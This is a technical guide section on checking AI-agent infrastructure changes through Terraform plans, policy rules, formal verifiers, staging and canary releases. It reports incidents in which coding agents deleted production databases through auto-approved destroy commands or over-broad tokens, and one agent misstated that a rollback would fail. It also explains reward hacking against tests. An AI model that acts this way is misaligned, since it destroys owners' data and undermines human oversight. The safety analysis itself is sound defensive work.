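The plan does reveal the problem. The state has an object at `aws_db_instance.main`, which no longer has an entry, and the configuration has an entry at `aws_db_instance.payments`, which has no object. Terraform therefore plans one deletion and one creation. The remedy is a `moved` block that declares the rename:

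```hcl
moved {
  from = aws_db_instance.main
  to   = aws_db_instance.payments
}
```

HashiCorp's *Refactor modules* explains that Terraform then looks in the state for an object at the old address and treats it as if it had always been at the new one. The only remaining difference is the storage size, which AWS can increase in place.

| Edit | `terraform validate` | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| New storage figure only | Passes | 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy |
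| New storage figure and name | Passes | 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy |
| New storage figure and name, with `moved` block | Passes | 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy |

When a change only renames a resource and includes a `moved` block, the Terraform plan shows 0 to add, 0 to change and 0 to destroy, as in the sample output in Bhat's *How to move a Terraform resource into a module using moved block*.

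If an agent cleaning up old code removes a `moved` block after the test system has applied the rename but before production has, production's next plan will again include deleting the database. HashiCorp strongly recommends keeping old `moved` blocks in shared modules for this reason.

### Why `prevent_destroy` doesn't help

The file above sets `prevent_destroy`, which makes Terraform refuse any plan that would destroy the object, including a plan to replace it. But the setting works only while it is in the configuration. According to HashiCorp's reference, removing a resource's configuration destroys the resource even if `prevent_destroy` was on. The rename moved the setting to `payments` and left the old address with no entry, so the object there was no longer protected.

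In the HashiCorp forum thread *Prevent_destroy with apply*, nurhun asked how to protect a resource in every case and was told to use a policy outside Terraform. Many cloud services offer such an option for individual resources. AWS, for example, rejects requests to delete a database that has deletion protection, even when the plan calls for it. Deletion protection is worth turning on for every production database. But the AWS permission that lets an agent enlarge a database also lets it turn off deletion protection, so a separate rule should block that change.

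### What a plan leaves out

Some values, such as the network address of a new database, don't exist until the provider has created the object. The plan marks them "known after apply", and a rule can't check them yet.

The provider can also reject a change that has a valid plan. In the second row of the table, AWS would refuse to create another database called `payments-prod` while the old one still existed. Terraform treats the creation and the deletion as unrelated steps, so the deletion could still go ahead and leave the company with no database. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes provider errors as late feedback. When a request fails, an agent has to guess whether the cause was outdated information, a hidden dependency, an exhausted quota or another operation in progress.

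Somebody may also change the system between the plan and its execution. Terraform can lock its state so that two runs don't collide, but people can still make changes through the AWS website, and other tools can still send their own requests. Li and colleagues give an example of two reasonable plans whose outcome depends on timing. One agent plans to delete a virtual machine permanently, while another plans to delete and recreate it. If the second agent goes first, the first agent's deletion fails, and it keeps retrying until it destroys the replacement. If the first agent goes first, the second finds the machine gone and recreates it.

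Li and colleagues are building a layer called CloudWeaver to prevent such conflicts. It intercepts each request and checks it against a shared record of the company's resources. Before forwarding the request, CloudWeaver locks the resources the request would affect and reserves any capacity the request needs. For example, while one agent creates a machine in a network, another can't delete that network. A simpler precaution for most teams is to send all production changes through a single pipeline.

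Finally, a plan lists changes to settings, and a small change can have a large effect on data or traffic. For example, moving an AWS database to a larger machine is an in-place update, which Terraform summarises as "1 to change", but the database is usually unavailable for part of the update. Reducing the backup retention period to zero produces the same summary, and it deletes the existing automatic backups.

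### Apply the plan that passed

Running `terraform apply` without a file computes a new plan, which may differ from the one that passed the checks. The build server should therefore save the plan, check it, and apply that same file:

```
terraform plan -out=change.tfplan
terraform show -json change.tfplan > plan.json
# run the policy rules on plan.json and stop if any rule fails
terraform apply change.tfplan
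```

Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state has changed since the plan was saved, but a manual change at AWS doesn't alter the state, so it can go unnoticed. Letting saved plans expire after an hour or so reduces this risk. Running plans on a schedule also helps, because they report drift, the differences between the state and the real objects. HashiCorp's *Machine-Readable UI* describes a separate message type for drift.

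Making a plan can itself cause harm, because a configuration can contain an "external" data source, which runs a program of the author's choice while Terraform is planning. If an agent wrote the configuration, the planning job should run in a sandbox with read-only credentials, and only the final step should have permission to change anything. Saved plans can also contain passwords in plain text, so the build server should restrict access to them and delete them after use.

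### Dry runs in Kubernetes and CloudFormation

Kubernetes runs programs in containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Engineers describe each object, such as a service or a database, in a file and send it to the cluster's server. The command `kubectl apply --dry-run=server` sends the file through almost the whole normal process. The server checks permissions, fills in default values, validates the object and applies the cluster's own policy rules, then stops before saving. Because nothing is saved, the dry run can't reveal that no machine has enough memory for the program or that its container image doesn't exist. The option `--dry-run=client` does far less because it never submits the change to the server.

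A dry run on the server requires the same permissions as the real change. An agent that can do the dry run can therefore also make the change, unless a separate service does the dry run for it.

CloudFormation is AWS's own counterpart to Terraform. Its preview, called a change set, lists which resources an edited template would add, modify or remove. For each modification, it also shows whether AWS would replace the resource, or "Conditional" if that depends on a value not yet known. An ordinary change set compares the new template with the previous one, so it can miss changes somebody made by hand.

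| | Terraform plan | Kubernetes server-side dry run | CloudFormation change set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for comparison | State and real objects | Object in the cluster | Previous template |
| Result of renaming the database's entry | One deletion, one creation | A second database, with the old one left in place | One removal, one addition |
| Change that can't happen in place | Replacement | Usually an error | Replacement |
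| How to apply exactly what passed | Apply the saved plan | Send the same file again, which the server evaluates afresh | Execute that change set |

The Kubernetes result in the second row can still cause harm, because the application may connect to the new, empty database. Many teams also use tools that delete any object no longer in the files, and these would delete the old database. CloudFormation handles deletion protection better than Terraform in one respect. A `DeletionPolicy` that tells AWS to keep a resource still applies after an edit removes the resource's entry, because AWS stores the previous template.

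### Policy rules over a plan

People can review a short plan but get careless after dozens in a day, whereas a policy engine checks every plan in full. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used engine, takes structured data and rules written in a language called Rego, and reports which rules the data breaks. HashiCorp's own engine, Sentinel, also runs between the plan and its execution, as HashiCorp's *Fannie Mae process for developing policy as code with Terraform Enterprise Sentinel* describes.

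In the plan's JSON form, the list `resource_changes` has an element for each resource, with its address and the actions Terraform intends to take. This rule blocks any plan that would delete a data store:

```rego
package terraform.data_stores

import rego.v1

data_stores := {"aws_db_instance", "aws_rds_cluster",
                "aws_dynamodb_table", "aws_s3_bucket"}

deny contains msg if {
    some rc in input.resource_changes
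    rc.type in data_stores
    "delete" in rc.change.actions
    msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [rc.address])
}
```

If all the lines inside the braces are true for some resource, OPA adds a message to the set `deny`. The build server stops if that set contains any messages.

Writing the third condition as `rc.change.actions == ["delete"]` would catch the renamed database but miss replacements, for which the list has two items. For example, if an agent sets `storage_encrypted = true` on an unencrypted database, Terraform plans to destroy the database and create an empty encrypted one, because AWS can't encrypt an existing database in place.

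| Change | Actions in the plan | Rule with `== ["delete"]` | Rule with `"delete" in` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename without `moved` block | `["delete"]` and `["create"]` | Blocks | Blocks |
| Turn on encryption | `["delete", "create"]` | Passes | Blocks |
| The same, with the new database created first | `["create", "delete"]` | Passes | Blocks |
| Rename with `moved` block, more storage | `["update"]` | Passes | Passes |

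Plans can also include the reason for a replacement. The documentation for OpenTofu, an open-source fork of Terraform, lists codes such as `replace_because_cannot_update`, but says that they are only display hints and that the set may change. A policy rule should therefore depend on the planned actions rather than the reason codes.

Even the better rule misses some harmful changes. HashiCorp's *Remove a resource from state* describes a `removed` block that can make Terraform stop managing a resource without destroying it. If an agent uses this block on a database and adds a new one under another name, the plan contains no deletion, but the application may end up with an empty database. The rule also allows the change that deletes the backups. A second rule can catch that change by comparing the old and new backup periods, because the plan includes the settings before and after each change.

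For a routine request, a rule that lists the allowed changes is safer than one that lists the forbidden ones. Here the task was to enlarge one database, so the rule can require that the plan's only change is an update to `aws_db_instance.payments` that sets storage to 200 and leaves every other setting the same. This rule accepts the rename only if it comes with a `moved` block. It also rejects the encryption and backup changes, even though whoever wrote the rule didn't think of them. Each kind of request needs its own rule, but a rule for a simple request takes only a few lines.

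### Errors in the rules themselves

A misspelt field name in Rego doesn't normally cause an error. If the rule above used `rc.change.action`, without the final "s", the condition would be undefined and the rule would never block anything. Values known only after apply can also make a rule give the wrong result. Suppose a rule should enforce the company's encryption key, but the same plan creates that key, so its identifier doesn't exist yet. A rule that blocks any key *different* from the approved one has nothing to compare and lets the plan through, while a rule that blocks everything *without* the approved key rejects a correct plan.

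A published benchmark has contained both kinds of mistake. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) revised a set of Terraform tasks and corrected rules that had rejected valid plans because some values were still unknown. After the revision, one rule still checked the wrong part of the plan, and two others were self-contradictory.

A team can find most such errors by saving a small set of plans, some that the rules must block and some that they must allow, and running the rules on all of them after every edit. The four changes in the table above would make a good start.

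### Checking every possible request

Rules like these match patterns in a file. This works well for deletions, which a plan lists explicitly, but less well for permissions, because people can write the same permission in many ways.

Suppose a storage bucket with payment records should accept requests only from the office network, 203.0.113.0/24. A pattern rule might forbid the range 0.0.0.0/0, which covers every IPv4 address. An agent trying to fix a connection problem could instead allow 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1. Each covers half of all addresses, so together they open the bucket to everyone, but neither matches the forbidden pattern. Pattern rules can also reject safe policies. A rule that forbids granting access to everybody (`"Principal": "*"`) would reject a policy containing that grant even if a condition limited access to the company's own accounts.

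AWS's Zelkova avoids this by translating access policies into logical formulas. Let A(r) mean that the new policy allows request r, and let B(r) mean that a reference policy allows it. A solver then searches for a request that satisfies

A(r) ∧ ¬B(r)

The solver checks whether the new policy allows any request that the reference forbids. If such a request exists, the solver can supply an example, here perhaps a request from 8.8.8.8. The result covers every possible request, however the agent wrote the policy, but it depends on the reference being correct.

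Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, applies the same idea to permissions inside an application, such as who may approve a refund. Its designers left out loops and other features that make programs hard to analyse. After an agent reorganises a set of Cedar policies, a solver can prove that the old and new versions give the same answer to every request, or find a request on which they differ. The proof doesn't cover the engine that enforces the policies, which must still be trusted.

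For networks, Batfish reads router and firewall configuration files, calculates the routes the devices would use, and searches for packets that meet a given description. An engineer could ask whether any packet from the internet can reach the database's port. If one can, Batfish shows an example and its path. This catches faults caused by a combination of files, such as a new route that bypasses a firewall whose own rules are correct. The result depends on how well Batfish models each manufacturer's equipment, and it doesn't show whether a link will be overloaded.

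The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) puts such checks at a "verification wall" between an agent and the network. The agent can read freely, but every action that would change something must pass a gate, which checks it against the collected evidence, the written policy and a list of conditions that must always hold.

### What infrastructure benchmarks measure

IaC-Eval (2024), an early benchmark of infrastructure code, has 458 Terraform tasks for AWS, each with a Rego rule that tests whether the plan meets the request. Jouini reports that GPT-4 solved 19.4% of the tasks, compared with 86.6% of a set of Python problems.

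*TerraFormer*, by Jana, Davidson and colleagues (2026), adds a test of edits to existing configurations, which is closer to what the agent did to the database. Claude Sonnet 3.7's edits produced a valid plan for 94% of the 740 tasks but satisfied the rule for only 52%. So about 44% of the edits with a valid plan didn't make the requested change, at least as the rule defined it. The researchers also used the results of `validate`, `plan` and OPA as rewards to train a 14-billion-parameter model. Its success rate on these edits rose from 36% to 55%, slightly above Sonnet 3.7's.

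The same gap appears with CloudFormation, even when the last check is a real deployment. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used error messages as feedback to get templates to deploy. According to Jana and colleagues, Claude 3.5's deployment rate rose from 30% to 95.5% over 15 rounds, but only 25% of the results matched the user's intent.

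A Terraform configuration that passes `validate` can still fail to produce a plan or fail a security scan. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven models on 17 tasks and ran two security scanners, Checkov and Trivy, on the configurations that passed `validate`. GPT-5.4 had the highest `validate` rate, 85%, but only 73% of its valid configurations produced a plan, the lowest share of the seven. When the prompt listed the scanners' rules, 124 of 134 configurations from Claude Opus 4 passed Trivy, but only 31 passed Checkov. Without any security instructions, 4 passed Trivy and none passed Checkov.

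Some of these failures are less serious than they look. Of the 413 failed plans, 346 failed because the model had declared a variable without giving it a value, which an engineer would normally supply. Two of the most common Checkov failures were missing event notifications and missing copies in another region, and many storage buckets need neither. A team that adopts a scanner should first turn off the rules it doesn't intend to follow, or agents will add expensive features the team doesn't want.

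These benchmarks also don't test for unwanted deletions, the most dangerous part of the database example. In IaC-Eval, the model writes each configuration from scratch, so the plan has nothing to delete. The edits in *TerraFormer* start from an existing file, but the planning check receives only the new configuration, so a rename would get the same score with or without a `moved` block. A high score on either benchmark is no evidence that an agent can safely change a running system. Measuring that requires tests that start from a recorded state and count unwanted deletions.

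### Astrogator

Unlike Terraform, Ansible uses programs called playbooks, which list tasks to run on existing machines, such as installing a package or copying a file. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a verifier for playbooks.

The user's request is first written as a formal query in restricted English, which the user can read and confirm. A hand-built knowledge base adds details such as a package's name on each operating system. Astrogator then translates the playbook into a simpler language and runs it on symbols instead of real files and users. It accepts the playbook if the resulting changes include everything in the query.

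The researchers had six models each write ten playbooks for each of 21 tasks, 1,260 in total. They tested nearly all on virtual machines running three versions of Linux and found 334 correct. The queries were written by hand.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct playbooks | 277 (83%) | 57 (17%) |
| 926 incorrect playbooks | 70 (8%) | 856 (92%) |

About 80% of the accepted playbooks were therefore correct, compared with 27% of all playbooks. In the acceptance formula, a pass multiplies the odds that a playbook is correct by about 11.

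One task accounts for 49 of the 70 false acceptances. The request was to copy a file from one place to another on the remote machine, but the playbooks copied it from the controlling computer. Astrogator accepted them because they would work if the controlling computer had the same file. It can report such assumptions to the user, but the experiment did not use these reports. Excluding this task, 93% of the accepted playbooks were correct, so the reports could be valuable if people read them.

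Seven other false acceptances are more worrying, because the playbooks did something extra and harmful. Some were supposed to create a file only if it didn't exist, but overwrote it every time. Others restarted the machine whether or not it needed a restart. Astrogator allows actions the query doesn't mention, much as the rule against deletions allows any other change to a database.

Most of the false rejections occurred because the knowledge base listed only one right answer for each question. For example, it listed the line `LC_ALL=C`, so Astrogator rejected `LC_ALL="C"`, which has the same effect. Another nine playbooks used shell commands, which Astrogator can't analyse.

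### Plan and policy feedback to agents

Jouini's revised benchmark, with 186 tasks, shows where candidates fail as the model gets more help. Each configuration had to pass `validate`, then `plan`, then an OPA rule. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Help given to the model | Passed all three | Failed `validate` | Failed `plan` | Failed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 76 | 15 | 18 |
| Access to documentation | 131 | 27 | 19 | 9 |
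| Documentation and up to three repairs | 157 | 8 | 7 | 14 |
| The same, with the rule visible | 173 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

Repairs increased the number of rule failures from 9 to 14, mainly because more configurations got far enough to be checked against the rules. When the model could read the rules, 11 of those 14 tasks passed. Many of these rules required a specific resource name, such as "example", that the request never mentioned and the model couldn't have guessed, so they rejected configurations that worked.

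The last row isn't a fair measure of skill, as Jouini acknowledges, because the rule in a benchmark contains part of the answer. A company's standing rules are different, because an agent has to know them to follow them. A ban on deleting databases, for example, should be in the agent's instructions as well as in the policy engine.

*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested three models' repairs of 70 faulty Terraform and Kubernetes files. A repair counted as successful if the file could still be parsed, Checkov no longer reported the original problem, and no new type of problem appeared. Every repair could be parsed, but only 32–50% met all three conditions on the first attempt. With Checkov's results as feedback and up to two retries, 68–92% did. In one case, the model had to encrypt a disk but instead removed the machine's public address. A hurried reviewer might have approved this change because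 it looks like a security improvement. After feedback, the model added the encryption.

The same scanner provided the feedback and judged the result, so the higher figure partly measures how well models pass Checkov's checks. The test also involved no running systems. Turning on encryption for an existing AWS database would pass the scan, but applying the plan would replace the database with an empty one. A repair loop for live infrastructure therefore needs to check the plan as well as the scan results.

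Every round should also repeat all the earlier checks. In the experiment by Vargas and colleagues, the models received the scanners' reports and revised their configurations once. WizardCoder's pass rate on Trivy rose from 0.5% to 42% of valid configurations, but the number of valid configurations fell from 397 to 171.

The wording of the feedback matters too. Jouini found that a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, often invented settings that don't exist and couldn't correct them, because Terraform rejected each one without naming the right setting. The database rule's message, "would be deleted", also doesn't explain how to fix the problem. A better message would add that a rename needs a `moved` block, and that the agent should stop and ask a person if the plan replaces the database for any other reason.

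## Staging environments and gradual release

A Terraform plan can't show how long a change will take or whether the application will still work afterwards. A team can find out by first making the change in a staging environment, a copy of the production system.

In the running example, suppose the payments database needs more storage because the company is about to alter its largest table. Each payment has a number in a 32-bit column, and the company has nearly reached the limit of 2,147,483,647. An agent writes a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database:

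```sql
ALTER TABLE payments ALTER COLUMN id TYPE bigint;
```

The line is correct, and with 1,000 test payments it finishes in milliseconds. But PostgreSQL, the database system in this example, makes the change by writing a new copy of the whole table, and it blocks all reads and writes to the table until the copy is finished. With 500 million payments, that could take 40 minutes, during which nobody can pay. Terraform's plan doesn't show this, because here Terraform manages the database server and not the tables inside it.

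A trial run also exposes faults that appear only when programs start up and exchange data. The new version of the payment service may crash at startup because it needs a setting that exists only on the developer's laptop, or it may lack permission to read the database password. A separate reporting service may still store payment numbers in 32 bits and fail on the first number that doesn't fit. Starting the services won't reveal this last fault, so the trial has to include a payment with a number above the 32-bit limit.

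### Five ways to try a change

| Option | What is real | Typical cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local emulator | The team's own code | Almost nothing | Permissions, limits and timing of the real cloud |
| Short-lived environment | Code and cloud services | Minutes, and a small cloud bill | Production data and traffic |
| Database branch or masked copy | Code, services, and the size and shape of the data | Storage, and the work of masking | Live traffic |
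| Shadow traffic | All of that, plus real requests | Up to a second full system | Effects on users and outside services |
| Canary release | Everything, for a few users | Some users meet the faults | Rare or slow faults |

An emulator imitates a cloud service on a laptop, as LocalStack does for AWS. It is fast enough for an agent to use after every edit, but it may accept a request that AWS would refuse. A short-lived environment uses the real services. The build server creates one for each change, runs the tests and deletes it. Because this job needs permission to delete cloud resources, it should run in a separate cloud account with no access to production.

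A database branch is a copy that shares its parent's storage and saves only the differences, so branching even a large database takes seconds. Neon, a database company, describes how the coding platform Replit uses branches to save an app's code and data together, so that users can preview or restore an earlier version. If the data is personal, the team needs a masked copy, with invented names and account numbers, but masking can remove the values that cause failures. For example, if every payee becomes "Test User", the copy no longer has the 90-character name that would be too long for a new column.

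With shadow traffic, the system sends the new version a copy of each live request and discards its response. A team replacing `split` could compare the new version's shares with the old version's on every real payment, which is differential testing with production inputs. The shadow version must not be able to reach the payment provider, or it will charge customers twice. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives a similar warning about artificial test traffic on a billing system, and adds that a cache shared with production can make the shadow version look faster than it is.

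### Rehearsing the migration and the restore

For the payments database, the rehearsal can begin with a backup, so that it tests the backup as well as the migration:

1. Restore last night's production backup as a new database in a separate account, and time it.
2. Compare the number of payments and the time of the newest one with production, and check that the shares of each payment add up to its total.
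3. Enlarge the storage and run the migration while a script makes test payments. Record how long the payments are blocked.
4. Run both the old and the new version of the payment service on the result, including payments numbered above the old limit.

AWS fetches much of a restored database's data only when a query first needs it, so the team should read the whole table once before timing the migration. The copy also has less traffic than production, so the migration runs faster there than it would in production.

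If payments stop for 40 minutes in the rehearsal, the agent can split the migration into stages. The first stage adds a second, 64-bit column, which takes a moment, and the service starts writing to both columns. A script copies the old numbers into the new column in small batches. The service then switches to the new column, and a later change removes the old one.

Restoring a backup needs regular practice too. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by alexeyondata, describes a nightly job that restores the latest backup in 20 to 30 minutes and counts the rows in one table. The job was set up after an incident covered below. It then stops the restored database, which costs only storage until the next night's copy replaces it. A row count proves that the database answers queries, but a month-old backup would also pass, which is why step 2 includes a comparison with production.

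### When the copy misleads

Even a staging environment that is a full copy of production differs from it. A service may have broad permissions in staging and narrow ones in production, so the first permission error occurs after release. A payment provider's test mode may approve every card instantly, while the real service sometimes takes ten seconds or declines the card. Staging also rarely has production's load, so a collision between requests that happens once in a million payments probably won't happen there.

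A worse problem is a test copy that isn't separate from the live files. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) reports on a developer who asked Claude Code to rebuild a test copy of some project files. In the copy, 614 folders were junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders, and these pointed to the live files. Clearing the copy deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds and damaged the project's Git history, which was on the same computer. Nothing checked that the copy was separate. An account with no write access to the live folders would have prevented the deletion, and a backup stored elsewhere would have let the developer restore the files.

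### Running a canary

A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results before releasing it more widely. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025 at CloudKitchens, which processes restaurant orders. A language model labels most of the company's releases as good or bad, so the count is approximate. According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation app Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

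The procedure for the payment service could be:

1. Choose a few metrics that users would notice, such as failed payments and response time. Google suggests a dozen at most, and advises against processor use, which can rise harmlessly.
2. Start some servers with the new code (the canary) and an equal number with the old code (the baseline), and give each group 5% of the traffic. Both groups have to be fresh, because servers that have run for days have full caches.
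3. Fix the threshold and the number of requests before looking at any results.
4. If the canary is worse by more than the threshold, return its traffic to the old version automatically. Otherwise, go to 10%, 50% and 100%, and check again at each stage.

Google calculates that if a new version fails 20% of requests, sending it 5% of traffic as a canary keeps the overall error rate at about 1%. An increase that small can be missed on a dashboard for the whole service, so the canary and the old version need separate metrics. The load balancer should set the canary's share of traffic so that it doesn't depend on the number of servers. At CloudKitchens, a service with two servers once had to send a quarter of its traffic to the canary, because adding one canary server and one baseline server brought the total to four.

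How long a canary should run depends on the fault it is meant to catch. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* suggests a few hours to a day for the first stage, which is enough to notice a fivefold rise in crashes but not a subtle decline. A canary that runs only at night will miss faults that appear only under heavy load. One that lasts 30 minutes shouldn't use a metric totalled over an hour, since the total includes errors from before the release.

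New metrics also produce false alarms. Dauginis and Chen start by only logging a new check's results, then let it page an engineer, and let it trigger a rollback only once it has proved reliable.

### How many requests are enough

Suppose 0.5% of payment requests normally fail, and the team wants to detect a rise to 1%. A one-sided two-proportion z-test asks whether the canary's error rate exceeds the baseline's by more than chance would explain. The number of requests needed in each group is about

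n = (z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ = 0.005, p₂ = 0.01, and p̄ is their average, 0.0075. If the team accepts a 5% chance of rolling back a good release and a 20% chance of missing the fault, then z_α = 1.645, z_β = 0.842, and n is about 3,700. If the service handles 20 requests a second, a 5% canary receives one a second and takes about an hour to receive that many.

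| Canary's error rate (baseline 0.5%) | Requests in each group | Wait at one request a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 68,000 | 19 hours |
| 1% | 3,700 | 1 hour |
| 2.5% | 460 | 8 minutes |

If the canary and the baseline each receive 3,700 requests and the baseline has 18 failures, the canary fails the test at 30 or more failures. Fisher's exact test, which Dauginis and Chen prefer for proportions in small samples, is slightly stricter and needs about 4,100 requests. Both tests assume that requests fail independently. If one customer's app retries a failing payment 50 times, the effective sample is much smaller than the number of requests.

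In the acceptance formula, this canary has a false rejection rate of 5% and, for a fault that doubles the error rate, a false acceptance rate of 20%. With ten independent metrics, each tested at 5%, about 40% of good releases would fail at least one test. Testing each metric at 0.5% brings the false rejection rate back to about 5%, but detecting the doubled error rate then takes about 7,000 requests. Repeating the test every minute and stopping at the first bad result also raises the false rejection rate, so the team should either wait for the full number of requests or use a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks.

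A canary can also look healthy because it is harming the other servers. Dauginis and Chen describe outages in which a new version changed the data format and then had fewer errors than the old one, because only the new version could read the new format. The payment numbers could cause the same fault if the canary creates payments above the old limit. The old servers may fail to read them, making the canary look better by comparison. CloudKitchens therefore also tracks whole operations across services, such as an order from start to finish.

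If all payments are in one table, the team can't run the database migration as a 5% canary. It can use a canary for each version of the payment service, but it has to rely on the rehearsal to check the migration.

### Steps that can't be rolled back

Rolling back to the old code doesn't undo what the new code has already done. If a faulty `split` has paid out money, the company has to ask for it back, and it can't unsend emails. AWS can't shrink a database's storage in place after enlarging it, though the only harm is the extra cost.

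The staged migration is easy to reverse until the service issues payment number 2,147,483,648. The old column can't hold that number, so from then on the old version of the service can't record new payments. The team should finish the canary well before this point and keep the old column until it is sure it won't need to roll back. Restoring a backup is a poor substitute for rollback, because it erases every payment made since the backup.

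A provider can delay deletions. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces that the hosting company now keeps volumes (storage disks) for 48 hours after someone deletes them through its API, a change it made after the PocketOS incident described below.

### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the production database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr gives the loss as 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeated it eleven times in capital letters, but it existed only in the prompts, and nothing enforced it. The app lacked the safeguard of separate development and production databases, which Lemkin hadn't realised. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had said a rollback wouldn't work. Replit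 has since separated the two databases, and its *Data recovery* describes how to restore the production one to an earlier point in time.

The Terraform deletion that led alexeyondata to set up nightly restores happened in February 2026. Claude Code was adding a new website to the Terraform project that ran DataTalks.Club, a platform for data courses. The agent had recommended keeping the two sites' infrastructure separate, but sharing it would save $5 to $10 a month. The state file was on an old computer, so Terraform treated everything as new and started creating duplicates. The owner noticed the long list of resources being created and stopped the run. While the agent was deleting the duplicates, the owner copied over an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked it, replaced the current state with the old one, and ran `terraform destroy`, which deleted the production database,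 the network and the servers.

In this incident, Terraform could have listed everything `destroy` would delete, including the production database, but the agent ran the command with automatic approval, so nobody checked the list. A rule against deleting data stores would have blocked the command if every run had to go through the build server. AWS's deletion protection was off. The automatic backups were deleted with the database, and recovery took 24 hours because only AWS support could find a remaining snapshot. A staging environment wouldn't have helped much, since the command was valid and the agent ran it with the wrong state file.

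In April 2026, an AI agent working on a staging task deleted the production environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it with an access token meant for a narrower purpose. One request deleted a storage volume on Railway. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* quotes the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

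Both articles report lasting data loss, but Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab adds that the token gave access to the customer's whole account, although narrower tokens were available. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used the API, which carried out deletions immediately. A Terraform plan or policy rule would not have caught the request either, because the agent sent it directly to Railway, but a token limited to staging would have blocked it.

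### Amazon's outages

News reports have linked several Amazon outages to AI, and Amazon disputes much of the coverage. According to Amazon, the largest of these outages, in October 2025, involved no AI agent. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes it to a timing fault in ordinary automation. One program writes plans for the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, and three others apply them. Before starting, each of the three checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. One of them ran so slowly that its plan was out of date by the time it wrote the main address, and it overwrote a newer plan. Another then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB with no address. The check ran too early to catch the fault. Repeating it as part of each write would have caught the old plan, much as Terraform rejects a saved plan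 once the state has changed. A staging environment would have shown the fault only if it happened to reproduce the same delay.

The December 2025 outage involved an agent. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a cost-management service was down for 13 hours. Amazon attributes the disruption to a role with the wrong permissions, "not AI", and says it affected one service in one region. The two accounts are compatible, since an agent can delete only what its role allows. Amazon doesn't mention the deletion in its statement, but says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so that check was presumably missing or optional before. Amazon also calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. The Decoder reports a narrower denial,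 that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service".

In March 2026, Amazon disputed the role of AI in a series of incidents at its online shop. Fortune (2026) reports that the Financial Times saw an internal document listing "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but that somebody deleted this reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Testing generated code couldn't have caught this, because the fault was in the advice. Amazon also concedes that its systems let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have. A gradual release is meant to limit such spread, but Amazon doesn't say whether the change went through one.

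## Generators that pass the check without doing the task

A team that measures a checker's false acceptance rate on a sample of wrong candidates assumes that later mistakes will resemble the sample. This assumption is reasonable for a generator that errs at random. If a model tends to round each share of a payment separately, which can lose a cent, it does so whether or not a test checks for the missing cent, so the test catches the fault about as often as it did in the sample.

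The assumption fails when somebody trains or selects the generator with the same check. Suppose `split` is tested only on ten payments and their expected shares. A function that returns those ten answers and gets every other payment wrong would almost never arise by accident, but it passes the test, so a process that favours high scores will favour it. Earning a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage is usually called reward hacking, a term that needn't imply bad intent. The UK's AI Security Institute has found this behaviour in every model it checked for it, but doesn't think the models are trying to deceive anyone, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

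### When the checker's verdict is the reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For code, the score usually comes from tests, and for proofs it comes from a proof checker. Because nobody grades the attempts by hand, developers can use a very large number of tasks. Many of the recent gains in AI reasoning came from this method, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The US standards agency NIST warns that developers have to design the tasks carefully, or the model may learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

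A small example shows how that happens. Suppose a model has two strategies for a task. It can write a real solution, which passes 60% of the time and is correct whenever it passes. Or it can take a shortcut, which passes 90% of the time and is always wrong. With one point for a pass, the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.9. At first the model takes the shortcut in only 1% of attempts. After each round, the developer trains it to imitate the attempts that passed, so the odds of the shortcut grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5:

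odds after n rounds = (0.01 / 0.99) × 1.5^n

| Rounds of training | Attempts using the shortcut | Attempts that pass | Attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 59% |
| 10 | 37% | 71% | 38% |
| 20 | 97% | 89% | 2% |

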